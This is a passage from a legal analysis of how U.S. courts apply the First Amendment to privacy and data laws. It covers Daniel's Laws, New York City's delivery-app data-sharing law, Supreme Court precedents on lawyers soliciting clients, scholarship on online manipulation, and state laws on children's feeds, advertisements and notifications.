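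In *IMDb v. Becerra* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, struck the law down. California argued that it was regulating the contract between the website and its subscribers, but the law also covered facts that IMDb had learned from the public. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech based on its content, and that speech was more like an encyclopedia entry than an advertisement. The court accepted that preventing age discrimination was a compelling interest. But California had not shown that better enforcement of its anti-discrimination laws would fail, and it had restricted only one kind of website while leaving everyone else free to publish the same information.

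The law in *IMDb* and the order in *Trans Union* both restricted the sharing of true facts about people. Publishing an actor's age receives more protection as speech than selling a record of a car loan, because anyone can read the age but only paying marketers can see the loan. This follows from the view that speech deserves most protection when it informs the public, though it seems backwards if the aim is to protect people from exposure. It also means that a law against selling profiles to advertisers has a better chance in court than a law against posting them online.

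The same problem arises with Daniel's Laws, which more than a dozen states have passed to hide the home addresses of judges, police officers and other officials. They are named after Judge Esther Salas's son, Daniel Anderl, whom a lawyer shot dead at her New Jersey home in 2020. The killer had found her address through people-search sites, which let anyone look up a person's address, phone number and relatives.

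West Virginia's version required written permission before anyone disclosed an official's home address or unlisted phone number in circumstances where a reasonable person would expect harassment or harm, and it allowed damages of $1,000 per violation. In August 2025 a federal trial judge held this provision invalid on its face. Davey, Raether and colleagues explain in *West Virginia’s Daniel’s Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* that the judge applied strict scrutiny because an address is a fact that people may want for many noncommercial reasons. Nobody disputed that protecting officials was a compelling interest, but a company could owe damages without being told that an address belonged to a protected person and without knowing it was doing anything wrong.

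The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for West Virginia, agreed on October 27, 2026. According to *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026), the court found that the law was content-based and made data companies liable in too many circumstances. It also found the law notably different from those of other states, many of which require notice before a lawsuit. A state could therefore still argue that a better-designed law would survive a court challenge.

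New Jersey's law lets officials and the relatives who live with them sue a business only if it keeps publishing their address or unlisted phone number after being told to stop. They can also assign their claims to someone else. Nearly 20,000 people assigned theirs to Atlas Data Privacy Corporation, which has sued many data companies, according to *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, a page by FIRE, a free speech group that opposes the law. FIRE objects that the law can stop a publisher from sharing an address even when it remains available in public records.

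The trial judge refused in 2024 to strike the law down. He applied the standard from *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a Supreme Court case about a newspaper that printed a rape victim's name. Under that standard, a state may punish someone for publishing true, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public significance only if the punishment is narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order. The judge thought New Jersey's law met this test, partly because he read it as requiring at least negligence. In 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court used the same standard to uphold the law as applied to a journalist who wanted to publish a police director's exact address. The journalist could still report that the director lived in a distant town.

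The data companies appealed to the Third Circuit, which asked the New Jersey Supreme Court what state of mind the law requires. By August 2026 the state court had answered that the law requires no particular state of mind for damages. Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reports that the Third Circuit had hinted this answer could be fatal to the law. The appeal was still open in September, when the Third Circuit refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

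Meanwhile a trial court applied the New Jersey law to Sterling Data Company, which helps Democratic campaigns with fundraising, a form of targeted persuasion. Sterling argued that its work was political speech. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports that the court agreed the law regulated political speech but upheld it anyway. If that ruling survives, a person's request to be left off a list could outweigh even a campaign's interest in finding donors. That would be strong protection for privacy, but it rests on threats to officials' lives, and few shoppers face such threats.

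### New York's forced sharing

New York City's law on delivery apps raised the reverse question of whether a government can make a company hand over customer data. DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats know each customer's full name, phone number, e-mail address, delivery address and orders. They use these records for their own marketing. DoorDash, for example, can show advertisements for new pizza restaurants to customers who regularly order pizza. The restaurant usually learns only the customer's first name, last initial and order.

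In 2021 the city required the apps to give a restaurant, on request, the contact details and orders of everyone who had bought its food through them. Customers could opt out, but only for one order at a time. Restaurant groups complained that the apps kept them from reaching their regular customers and used those customers' data to advertise competing restaurants. The apps sued, arguing that the law would violate customers' privacy and help restaurants poach the apps' customers.

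The Second Circuit ruled for the apps in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* on August 5, 2026. The city had asked for the lenient *Zauderer* test, arguing that access to customers was the service the apps sold. Judge Richard Wesley replied that facts about customers are not facts about the service. A city might require an app to disclose its commissions or how it ranks restaurants, but a customer's phone number does not help a restaurant judge the app's terms. On this reasoning, a law requiring a company to explain how its advertising system chooses an audience would be more likely to qualify for the lenient test than one requiring it to hand over data about the people in that audience.

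Wesley then assumed in the city's favor that the law regulated only commercial speech and that its goals were substantial. The law still failed the last step of the *Central Hudson* test. The city could have required data sharing only for customers who opted in, as Uber Eats already did under some agreements. It could also have let customers opt out once, but a customer who opted out on Monday had to do so again on Tuesday. The city said that either alternative would mean sharing less data, and Wesley pointed out that this data was the speech the law compelled. He had no evidence that messages to unwilling customers would bring restaurants more orders rather than land in spam folders.

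Opt-in burdened speech more than opt-out in *U.S. West* but less here, because a default works against whichever party needs consent. Requiring consent first reduces what a company can say when a law restricts its speech, and what it must say when a law compels its speech. A court that considers only how much a rule burdens speech will therefore favor opt-out for privacy laws and opt-in for forced sharing, and customers' wishes will matter mainly as a measure of that burden.

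Judge Michael Park agreed with the opinion but had a more fundamental objection, that the city was simply favoring one industry over another, which he did not regard as a substantial interest. Cities and states often favor industries through taxes and licenses, and his view, which the other two judges did not adopt, would make it much harder for them to do so through data laws. The court did not decide whether sharing customer data is speech, because the city did not contest the point on appeal.

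The table compares these laws with Vermont's. "Survived early challenge" means a judge refused to strike the law down or dismiss a suit under it before trial.

| Law and case | What it restricted | How it was drawn | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC rule on phone records, *U.S. West* (1999) | Use by the phone company | Opt-in | *Central Hudson* | Struck down |
| Federal credit reporting law, *Trans Union* (2001) | Disclosure to marketers | Listed purposes only | Intermediate | Upheld |
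| FCC rule on marketing partners, *National Cable* (2009) | Disclosure to partners | Opt-in | *Central Hudson* | Upheld |
| Vermont prescribing law, *Sorrell* (2011) | Disclosure and use for marketing | Barred unless doctor consented | Heightened; failed *Central Hudson* | Struck down |
| Federal driver records law, *Dahlstrom* (2015) | Collection | Listed purposes only | Rational basis | Upheld |
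| Same law, same case | Disclosure by a newspaper | Listed purposes only | Intermediate | Upheld as applied |
| California law on actors' ages, *IMDb* (2020) | Publication | Removal at subscriber's request | Strict | Struck down |
| Maine internet provider law, *ACA Connects* (2020) | Use and disclosure | Opt-in | Intermediate | Survived early challenge |
| Illinois biometric law, *Clearview* (2022) | Collection | Written opt-in | Intermediate | Survived early challenge |
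| Federal video privacy law, *Saunders* (2024) | Disclosure | Consent, with exceptions | Intermediate | Survived early challenge |
| Federal TikTok law, *TikTok* (2025) | Foreign access to data | Sale or ban | Intermediate, assumed to apply | Upheld |
| New York City delivery law, *DoorDash* (2026) | Nothing; it forced disclosure | Opt-out for each order | *Central Hudson* | Struck down as applied |
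| West Virginia Daniel's Law (2026) | Publication | Written permission | Strict | Struck down |
| New Jersey Daniel's Law | Publication | Removal on request | *Florida Star* | Survived early challenge; appeal pending |

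## Lawyers' letters to accident victims: precedents on timing and pressure

Privacy laws mostly govern who may hold or share a record, and seldom when a seller may approach the person it describes. Yet a person may find the same offer easy to refuse on one day and hard to refuse on another. The Supreme Court's closest precedents on timing are four cases, decided between 1978 and 1995, about lawyers and accountants seeking clients. The states defended their limits on solicitation by arguing, as legislatures now do about AI, that professional persuaders can take advantage of people who are in no condition to judge an offer.

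### A hospital room and an executive's office

In February 1974 an Ohio lawyer named Ohralik learned that an uninsured driver had hit a car driven by Carol McClintock, an 18-year-old he knew slightly. He telephoned her parents, then went to the hospital, where she was lying in traction, and asked her to hire him. She wanted to talk to her parents first. Two days later he came back, and she signed a contract giving him a third of any money she recovered.

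Ohralik also went uninvited to see McClintock's passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, on the day she came home from the hospital, and secretly taped the conversation. He gave her a "little tip" that the McClintocks' insurance might pay her up to $12,500. Holbert, also 18, said she did not really understand what was happening, but she answered "O.K." when he offered to represent her. Her mother tried to call it off the next day, but Ohralik insisted that the agreement was binding. McClintock eventually dismissed him too. He sued her for breach of contract, and she settled by paying him $4,166.66, a third of her insurance money.

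Ohio suspended Albert Ohralik from practice for soliciting two young women in person after they were injured in a car accident, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the punishment in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978). Justice Lewis Powell gave two main reasons. First, a reader can ignore an advertisement, but a lawyer at the bedside can press for an immediate answer and leave no time to compare or reflect, and an injured person is especially easy to sway. Second, usually no one else witnesses such conversations, so the state could rarely prove what the lawyer had said. Ohio could therefore enforce a preventive rule without proving that Ohralik had harmed either woman.

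Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but pointed out that Ohralik's tip was apparently correct, and that people who know no lawyers may never learn their rights unless one approaches them. Powell partly answered this by noting that Ohio's rule let a lawyer give a stranger unsolicited legal advice and only barred him from accepting paid work that resulted from it. The rule is a useful model for a legislature that wants to limit pressure without banning speech.

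Florida tried to extend the same reasoning to accountants. Scott Fane had built an accounting practice in New Jersey by telephoning business executives and arranging meetings. In 1985 he moved to Florida, which banned accountants from making uninvited calls and visits to potential clients. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban for business clients, 8–1, in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Fane's prospects met him in their own offices at times they chose, usually already had an accountant, and checked references before hiring another. He called them "sophisticated and experienced" and later used the same phrase for Vermont's doctors in *Sorrell*.

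Florida's evidence was also weak. The state relied on an affidavit from a former chairman of its accountancy board, who thought that accountants who solicited clients must need the work and might bend the rules to keep it. The accountants' national institute had reported in 1981 that it knew of no data supporting such theories. Twenty-one states placed no specific restrictions on this solicitation, and Florida offered no example of harm from any of them. Kennedy held that a state must show that the harms it describes are real and that its rule will reduce them "to a material degree". That requirement also applies to preventive rules, so *Ohralik* did not excuse Florida from proving its case.

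Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, the only dissenter, thought an expert's authority could overawe a client in accounting as well as law. She also doubted that the average small-business owner was more sophisticated than an individual rich enough to need an accountant. Her second point is a good one, because being a business client, like age or occupation, is only a rough guide to how well someone can resist a sales pitch. This is one reason a legislature might prefer to protect people according to their situation.

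Kennedy also praised solicitation because it lets sellers direct their proposals to the people most likely to be interested. A company that buys behavioral data could defend targeting on the same ground.

### Letters that can wait

A letter puts less pressure on its recipient than a visit does. In 1985 a Kentucky lawyer, Shapero, asked the state's commission on lawyer advertising to approve a letter to people facing foreclosure lawsuits. It warned them that they might be about to lose their homes, offered free information and urged them to "Call NOW, don't wait". The commission did not find the letter false or misleading, but rejected it because Kentucky barred written advertisements prompted by a specific event in the recipient's life. The state's highest court replaced that rule with a similar one, which let lawyers write to people who might need legal help but not to people they knew needed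 it.

In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), six U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected Kentucky's new ban on targeted letters from lawyers. Justice William Brennan reasoned that Shapero could have mailed everyone in the state a letter asking whether they faced foreclosure, and that a state may not ban speech "merely because it is more efficient". Kentucky argued that people about to lose their homes have impaired judgment. Brennan answered that they would be just as overwhelmed when reading a newspaper advertisement, so the question was whether the mode of communication made them easy to exploit. He concluded that a letter does not, because the reader can put it in a drawer or throw it away.

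Brennan admitted that a personalized letter carried more risk than one that was merely targeted. Personal details might lead the reader to overestimate how well the lawyer knew her case or how serious it was, and a letter sent to the wrong person might persuade her that she had a problem she did not have. He thought the state could address these risks by requiring lawyers to file their letters with an agency, prove the facts in them, explain how they had discovered those facts, and label each letter as an advertisement.

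These remedies suit a lawyer who sends everyone the same letter. Software that writes a different message for each person could produce far more letters than an agency could read, though the agency could ask for samples, or for the instructions and data used to write them. O'Connor had already noted a related weakness in her dissent. Other lawyers rarely see a private letter, so a lawyer's concern for his reputation restrains him less there than in a public advertisement, which other lawyers see and judge him by.

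In 1990 Florida barred personal injury lawyers from writing to accident victims or their relatives for thirty days after the accident. Stewart McHenry, a lawyer who routinely sent such letters sooner, sued along with his referral service, Went For It. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule 5–4, with Justice O'Connor writing for the majority.

### Thirty days and a survey

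The Florida Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, had studied lawyer advertising for two years and gave the trial court a 106-page summary. Lawyers were mailing 700,000 solicitations a year in Florida, about 280,000 of them to accident victims or survivors. In a survey of Florida adults, 54 percent said that contacting people about accidents or similar events violated their privacy. The Bar also surveyed people who had received mail from lawyers in 1987:

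| What recipients said | Share |
|---|---|
| The letters were designed to take advantage of "gullible or unstable people" | 45% |
| The letters were annoying or irritating | 34% |
| They now thought less of lawyers and the judicial process | 27% |
| The letters invaded their privacy | 26% |
| The letters made them angry | 24% |

The summary also included complaints. One man said a lawyer had written to his mother three days after his father's funeral, and another said a letter had reached his nephew's family on the day of the nephew's funeral.

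Kennedy, who had written the *Edenfield* opinion two years earlier, dissented and attacked this evidence. He objected that the summary left out the surveys, did not explain their methods and gave little information about sample sizes. He found only 34 pages that arguably dealt with letters, and only two of those summarized a study of Floridians' opinions of them. When a justice asked what a typical injured person receives in the mail, the Bar's lawyer said that he did not know and that the record did not show this. O'Connor replied that the other side had never rebutted the study, and that the Court's cases did not require data to come with "a surfeit of background information".

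Kennedy was right that the evidence was thin. The survey, as O'Connor described it, covered people who had received lawyers' mail at any time in 1987, so it could not show whether a letter in the first month upset people more than a later one. Three-quarters of the recipients surveyed did not report being angry. The complaints about funerals addressed timing more directly, but complaints come from people who are upset, so they could not show how common that reaction was. Florida still won, which suggests that a flawed study gives a state a much better chance than the affidavit Florida had offered in the accountants' case.

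O'Connor distinguished *Shapero* partly because Kentucky had banned all targeted letters indefinitely, had offered no evidence of harm and had not defended its rule as a protection of privacy. Florida's ban was short and easy to follow, and lawyers there could still advertise on television, on billboards, in telephone directories and in letters to the general public. The challengers objected that the ban covered people with trivial injuries, but she found it hard to imagine a workable rule that sorted accidents by how much grief they caused.

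The two opinions disagree about when a letter invades privacy. Brennan had written that the invasion, if there was one, happened when the lawyer discovered the recipient's troubles, and that sending the letter added nothing. O'Connor thought the harm lay in confronting people with the accident "while wounds are still open". Brennan's view fits a limit on inferring that someone is in distress, and O'Connor's fits a limit on sending them advertisements during it. A legislature that wants both limits could cite both opinions, but it would need separate evidence for each.

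Kennedy argued that the letters' offensiveness could not justify the ban, and that the Bar's concern for its reputation was "censorship pure and simple". He also pointed out that insurers' adjusters could still visit the victim during those thirty days to gather evidence or offer a settlement, while the victim's potential lawyer had to stay silent. He thought the ban would most hurt people who did not know they needed a lawyer quickly. This is the best argument against a waiting period that binds only some of the people who want to reach someone in trouble. O'Connor answered that nobody had identified a victim harmed by the delay.

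O'Connor relied heavily on Florida's interest in public respect for lawyers, whom the state licenses and whose work the courts depend on. She distinguished earlier rulings against paternalism on the ground that a government may act in its own interests, or on behalf of a profession it regulates. Most regulators of advertising would lack this argument. A state that made online clothing shops wait before writing to grieving customers, for example, would have to rely on privacy or on harm to the customers.

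An AI chatbot falls between a letter and a visitor. Like Ohralik, it can answer doubts as they arise and ask for a decision on the spot, but its user can close the window more easily than a patient in traction can leave the room. It also usually leaves a transcript, which removes much of the problem of proof that concerned Powell if the company keeps it and the state can obtain it. Under these precedents, a state could more easily defend a brief limit on chatbots that press distressed people to buy than a ban on targeted e-mail.

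### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Powell wrote of overreaching and undue influence, while scholars now tend to ask whether a message is manipulative. Suppose a woman is awake at two in the morning after a breakup. An app on her phone records her typing and deleting messages and searching for her former partner's name, and software infers that she is distressed. Within a minute, an online casino offers her $20 in free bets if she starts playing within the hour. The offer is truthful, and gambling is legal where she lives. She can ignore it as easily as a letter, but the deadline is meant to stop her from setting it aside to consider later.

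Ryan Calo, a law professor, would regard the casino's offer as a clear case of the manipulation he describes in *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014). He writes that companies have long exploited mental habits that most people share, for instance by charging $9.99 so that a price looks closer to $9 than to $10, and that data now let them find, and even trigger, one person's weaknesses. His examples include a doughnut shop that texts an obese man when he is least able to resist a snack, and a marketing study that purported to show that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and recommended selling them beauty products at these "prime vulnerability moments".

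Calo conceded that earlier writers had not explained when using data against a consumer becomes a problem that justifies legal action. He asked, for example, how texting people when they are most impulsive differs from putting sweets beside the till. One difference is that every customer passes the till and can learn to expect the sweets, while the woman does not know that the casino is watching for her bad nights. But the word "against" is difficult to apply. If a counseling service used the same inference to offer her an appointment, most people would say it was using the data for her, and a court would have to decide which messages serve a person's interests. Two of his remedies avoid that problem. Companies could submit their plans to review boards modeled on those for research with human subjects, or they could be required to sell a more private version of their service.

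*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers a narrower test. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. It treats the loss of autonomy as a deeper harm than the loss of money. Their companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), cites journalists' reports that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering such a tool.

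The casino's message meets this definition because its timing is hidden and exploits her state. If the message began by telling her that she had received it because she seemed upset, the influence would no longer be covert, but she would be just as upset and the bets just as tempting. A company that admits what it is doing could therefore fall outside the definition. But few casinos would want to send that sentence, and a law requiring it might end the practice. A state could also defend such a law more easily than a ban if a court treated the sentence as a plain fact and applied the lenient *Zauderer* test.

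Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, disputes that manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk describes it as "sometimes hidden, always careless", meaning the manipulator does not care whether the influence gives the person good reasons to act. That description fits automated advertising rather well. If the casino trained its software only to increase bets, the software would choose whatever moment got the woman to bet more, whether or not she had any reason to gamble. A court could find evidence of this carelessness in what the casino trained the software to maximize, without having to establish anyone's intent. But much ordinary advertising is careless in the same sense, including the catchy jingles that Kennedy protected in *Sorrell*.

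Two other law professors have tried to fit manipulation into First Amendment doctrine. Micah Berman argued in 2015 that courts protect advertising for the information it gives consumers, so marketing that works by bypassing conscious thought has a weaker claim to protection. The casino's message informs her of the offer and its deadline, but its timing bypasses her judgment and gives her no information. On Berman's reasoning, the state would do better to regulate the timing and leave the offer alone.

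Helen Norton argued in 2021 that courts should treat some manipulative advertising like misleading advertising, which a state may ban at the first step of the *Central Hudson* test. Under that approach, the state could ban the casino's message without passing the later steps. The outcome would depend almost entirely on how a judge defined "manipulative".

Critics of such proposals object that "manipulative" is too vague for a legal test. A charity that asks for donations the day after a flood is using emotion to persuade, and so is a campaign that shows smokers a dying patient. An official who dislikes a message can easily call it manipulative. Kennedy made the underlying point in his dissent in *Went For It*, writing that "Self-assurance has always been the hallmark of a censor". Defenders can answer that courts already apply terms such as "undue influence" and "misleading" without precise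 definitions. But judges have worked out what undue influence means over centuries of contract disputes, and Powell applied the idea to a lawyer standing over a hospital bed, where there was little doubt that it fit.

A state can avoid much of the difficulty by not mentioning manipulation in the law. The European Union explicitly bans certain manipulative AI, but Florida's rule instead set a number of days that lawyers had to wait after an accident, so they could easily tell how to comply. A similar rule might bar gambling companies from using inferences about a person's emotional state to decide when to send an offer, and an inspector could check a company's records to see which data its software used.

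Such a rule would still be a content-based limit on truthful advertising, so the state would need evidence that these offers harm the people who receive them. A study of gamblers' losses after messages timed this way would be more useful than a survey of how people feel about the messages. The rule would also have to be narrow. If it covered every advertiser, it would restrict counseling services as well as casinos, just as Florida's rule restricted lawyers whose help some victims needed. The state could exempt services it considered helpful, but with enough exemptions the law would start to resemble Vermont's.

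## Children's data: feeds, advertisements and night-time notifications

The Supreme Court trusted doctors and business executives to judge a sales pitch for themselves, but it was more willing to protect two injured eighteen-year-olds from a lawyer seeking their business. States should therefore have the best chance of defending limits on targeting when those limits protect children. Since 2022, several states have passed laws that restrict what online services may do with children's data.

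Suppose a fourteen-year-old in California watches three videos about dieting to the end, and the app fills her feed with more of them. A company that sells diet tea pays to reach girls who watch such videos. At one in the morning her phone buzzes because a creator she likes has posted. States have tried to regulate the feed, the advertisement and the notification separately, and California has also tried to ban uses of her data that harm her.

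| Law | What it limits for people under 18 | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 976, feeds | Feeds built from data about the user, unless a parent consents | None, because the judge saw no protected expression | State may enforce (August 2026); companies appealed |
| Louisiana advertising ban | Targeted advertisements on social media | Heightened | Trial court ruled against the state |
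| Texas HB 18 | Targeted advertisements | Strict | Trial court blocked the ban (February 2025) |
| California SB 976, notifications | Notifications at night and in school hours | Intermediate | Trial court blocked the limits (December 2024); state did not appeal |
| California Design Code, data rules | Profiling by default and harmful uses of data | Vagueness | Appeals court kept the rules blocked (March 2026) |

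### Feeds that follow the viewer

California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, usually called SB 976, in 2024. The legislature had found that about 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and that more than a third use it almost constantly. SB 976 bars online services from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers any feed that selects or ranks users' posts using information provided by the viewer or otherwise linked to the viewer or her device, whether or not the feed is addictive.

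The fourteen-year-old could still search for dieting videos and follow the people who make them, but the service could not use the videos she finished to recommend more. The law does not cover websites where users interact only to trade or review products, so an online shop could still recommend diet tea based on her purchases. Until the end of 2026, the law protects only users a company knows are minors. From January 1, 2027, a company must treat users as minors unless it has reasonably determined that they are adults.

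NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, asked a federal court to block the law. Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules in December 2024, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in September 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the appeals court reasoned that an algorithm is more likely to count as expression the more it carries out the directions of human editors. One that merely gives users what their behavior suggests they want "probably is not expressive", the court wrote, addressing a question that *Moody* had left open.

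The answer therefore depended on how each feed works. NetChoice had more than a hundred members but named only six platforms it thought the law covered, and it explained how three of them worked. The court held that the companies would have to take part in the case themselves. It also rejected the facial challenge, because NetChoice had not shown what else the law covered. Judge Nelson wondered whether it covered the websites of ESPN and Airbnb, among thousands of others.

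In that case, a limit on data fared better than a limit on a message. SB 976 also barred platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because platforms could show the post but not its like count, and it rejected the rule because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. Another provision made minors' posts visible only to people connected to them. The court found it content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors who cannot seek approval from a worldwide audience will probably spend less time on the apps.

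Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately and described their feeds in detail. Each company first removes or demotes posts that break its written standards, such as hate speech. Software then predicts how a particular user will respond to each post that remains. Meta's models estimate the probability that she will like it, comment on it or watch it to the end, and combine these estimates into one score. In simplified form, the score might be

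*S* = *a* · p(like) + *b* · p(comment) + *c* · p(finish),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that reflect how much the company values each response. Suppose the weights are 1, 5 and 2. If the girl has a 20 percent chance of liking a dieting video, a 2 percent chance of commenting and a 60 percent chance of finishing it, the video scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.5. A science video with chances of 10, 4 and 20 percent scores 0.7, so the dieting video comes first. Nothing in the formula refers to dieting or science.

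The *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), issued on August 5, distinguishes removing posts from ranking them. In Judge Davila's opinion, a company that removes hate speech expresses its view that hate speech is bad, but ranking posts by predicted response expresses no view because it is "merely a mirror" of the user's apparent interests. The companies argued that their employees had chosen the goals and built the software, and that the feed carried a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Davila answered that the software, not the company, chose the posts. He added that the ranking systems may promote posts about self-harm that the companies' own standards condemn.

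He drew partly on EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars*, which Ryan Calo, Neil Richards and Frank Pasquale joined. The brief argues that profiling software evaluates users rather than messages, and that telling a machine to maximize use of a product gives it a goal with no expressive content. Clay Calvert opposed the order in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), arguing that it harms the platforms' First Amendment rights and minors' ability to find lawful posts efficiently.

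The mirror comparison is not entirely convincing. A bookseller who recommends a crime novel because the customer has bought six others may have no opinion about crime novels, yet a law against the recommendation would look like a limit on speech. Davila could answer that the bookseller at least picked the book. But a company could move its feed along the Ninth Circuit's spectrum by adding an editorial goal, such as favoring educational videos, and still use nearly as much data about each child.

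The companies also relied on *Sorrell*, since detailers had used prescribing records to make their pitches more effective. Davila agreed that data about an audience can make a message more compelling, but he distinguished the case because detailers already had a message, to prescribe their company's drug, whereas a feed might contain anything. This distinction does little to help a state limit personalized advertising, because an advertisement for diet tea has a message no matter how the seller picks its audience. A system that writes a different sales pitch for each reader is even less like the feeds Davila described.

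Later in August he refused to suspend the feed rules during the companies' appeal, finding that compliance would not cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to block the rules, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

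Davila's reasoning about expression does not depend on the viewer's age. If a feed based on a viewer's behavior is not speech, a state could require adults' consent too, with only a rational basis. He answered the claim that users have a right to receive posts by pointing to their freedom to search, which adults also have. If the Ninth Circuit decides that these feeds are speech, California will have to rely on its interest in children's mental health and on parents' power to consent, neither of which would support a similar law for adults.

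### Targeted advertisements

Louisiana barred social media companies from showing targeted advertisements to minors. HB 18, a Texas law passed in 2023, included a similar ban for online services where users socialize. Federal trial courts ruled against both states. Their main reasons, between them, were that the states had no proof that targeting itself harms children and that letting families opt out would burden less speech.

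A state that wants to ban advertisements targeted with children's data would have difficulty proving that the targeting itself causes harm. If an advertisement for diet tea harms a fourteen-year-old, the cause may be the tea or a false promise about it, and she could see the same advertisement on a bus. The state would need evidence that children who see advertisements chosen from their data fare worse than children who see other advertisements. Even with that evidence, a ban on all targeting would also stop a tutoring service from targeting students who search for help with algebra. *Edenfield* required states to show that the harms they describe are real, and the courts did not waive that requirement for young audiences.

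The second objection is that an opt-out would probably leave most targeting in place, because children seldom change their settings and few parents may know that the settings exist. A state could argue that an opt-out is therefore ineffective. The Tenth Circuit rejected much the same argument about telephone customers in *U.S. West*, but it was thinking of adults. A court might more readily accept that a child's failure to object is weak evidence of what she or her parents want.

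Texas also faced a stricter test because of how its law defined the services it covered. A federal trial court there held in two rulings that the law was content-based because it applied only to services that host social interaction. The whole law therefore faced strict scrutiny, although a limit on advertising would ordinarily face the easier *Central Hudson* test. Appeals courts have since been more lenient toward other states' laws. In the 2025 case, the Ninth Circuit found California's definition content-neutral because it also covers websites that are not social media. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Eleventh Circuit went further that year, holding that a Florida law defining social media platforms partly by their "addictive features" referred to a form of expression, not a subject, so intermediate scrutiny applied.

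Both objections to the advertising bans would apply at least as strongly to a ban that protected adults, because a state has a weaker interest in shielding adults from truthful advertisements and can more easily expect them to opt out themselves.

Limiting data collection may be a safer way to restrict the same advertisements. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under thirteen, but it does not protect teenagers. The Congressional Research Service reports that by August 2026 the Senate had passed a bill on how platforms use and disclose minors' information, including teenagers'.

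### Notifications at night and during school

SB 976 also barred covered services from sending a minor notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year, unless a parent agreed. Davila blocked this part of the law in December 2024, and California did not appeal.

The trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny and found that California's limit on night-time notifications left out too much. ESPN could still wake a child with the news that her team had won a championship, but Facebook could not send her the same news. If the state wants children to sleep, it has little reason to treat the two notifications differently. California could answer that alerts from an app with a personalized feed draw a child into an hour of scrolling and a sports score does not, but it would need evidence for that. The court did not rule out all limits on night-time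 notifications, so a rule that covered every app might do better in court, even though it would restrict more speech.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, restricts personalized feeds and bars notifications about them between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. The notification ban covers fewer hours than California's, leaving out school hours, but like California's it applies only to services with personalized feeds, so it is open to the same objection. The law takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general finalizes its rules, which her office proposed in September 2025.

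Courts have also considered the timing of notifications where no statute regulates it. Hundreds of families and school districts sued the largest platforms, claiming that the companies had designed their products to addict children, in part by timing and clustering notifications to draw them back. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal trial judge in California, held that the First Amendment barred the notification claim as to the companies' own notifications, because she saw no way to hold them liable without requiring them to change when and how much they published. She let other claims go forward, including some about parental controls. Her court later mostly refused to decide the states' related case against Meta without a trial and prepared it for an advisory jury, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*.

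This ruling is a serious obstacle to limits on timing, and it would apply equally to adults, since the companies won the point even though the users in the case were children. But governments can regulate the timing of protected speech. A city may keep loudspeaker trucks off residential streets at night, and federal rules bar telephone sales calls to homes before 8 a.m. and after 9 p.m. A statute that sets fixed hours also gives companies advance notice, which they lack when a jury decides afterwards that their notifications were too frequent.

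A state that limited only advertisements could also rely on *Went For It*, which upheld Florida's rule that lawyers wait thirty days before soliciting accident victims by mail. To defend a ban on sending children offers in the middle of the night, the state would want evidence comparable to Florida's, perhaps on lost sleep or regretted purchases. The notification rules in California and New York cover far more than advertising, including a message that a friend has posted a photograph, so courts have had less reason to treat them like Florida's waiting period.

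### Using data against a child's interests

The broadest of these laws is the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022. It covers businesses whose online services people under eighteen are likely to use, with penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Four of its provisions limit the use of data:

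1. A business may not use a child's personal information if it knows or has reason to know that the use is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being.
2. It may not profile a child by default unless it has appropriate safeguards. It must also either need the profile for the part of the service she is actively using or have a compelling reason to think that profiling is in "the best interests of children".
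3. It may not collect, sell, share or keep information that the service does not need, with a similar exception for children's best interests.
4. It may not use information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, with the same exception.

A separate provision bars "dark patterns" (interfaces that undermine a user's choices) that lead children to give up privacy or act in ways that harm them.

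The first provision might forbid the app from using a fourteen-year-old's profile to advertise diet tea to her, even if someone had turned profiling on. The second could require the app to stop building that profile from her dieting videos unless someone had turned profiling on.

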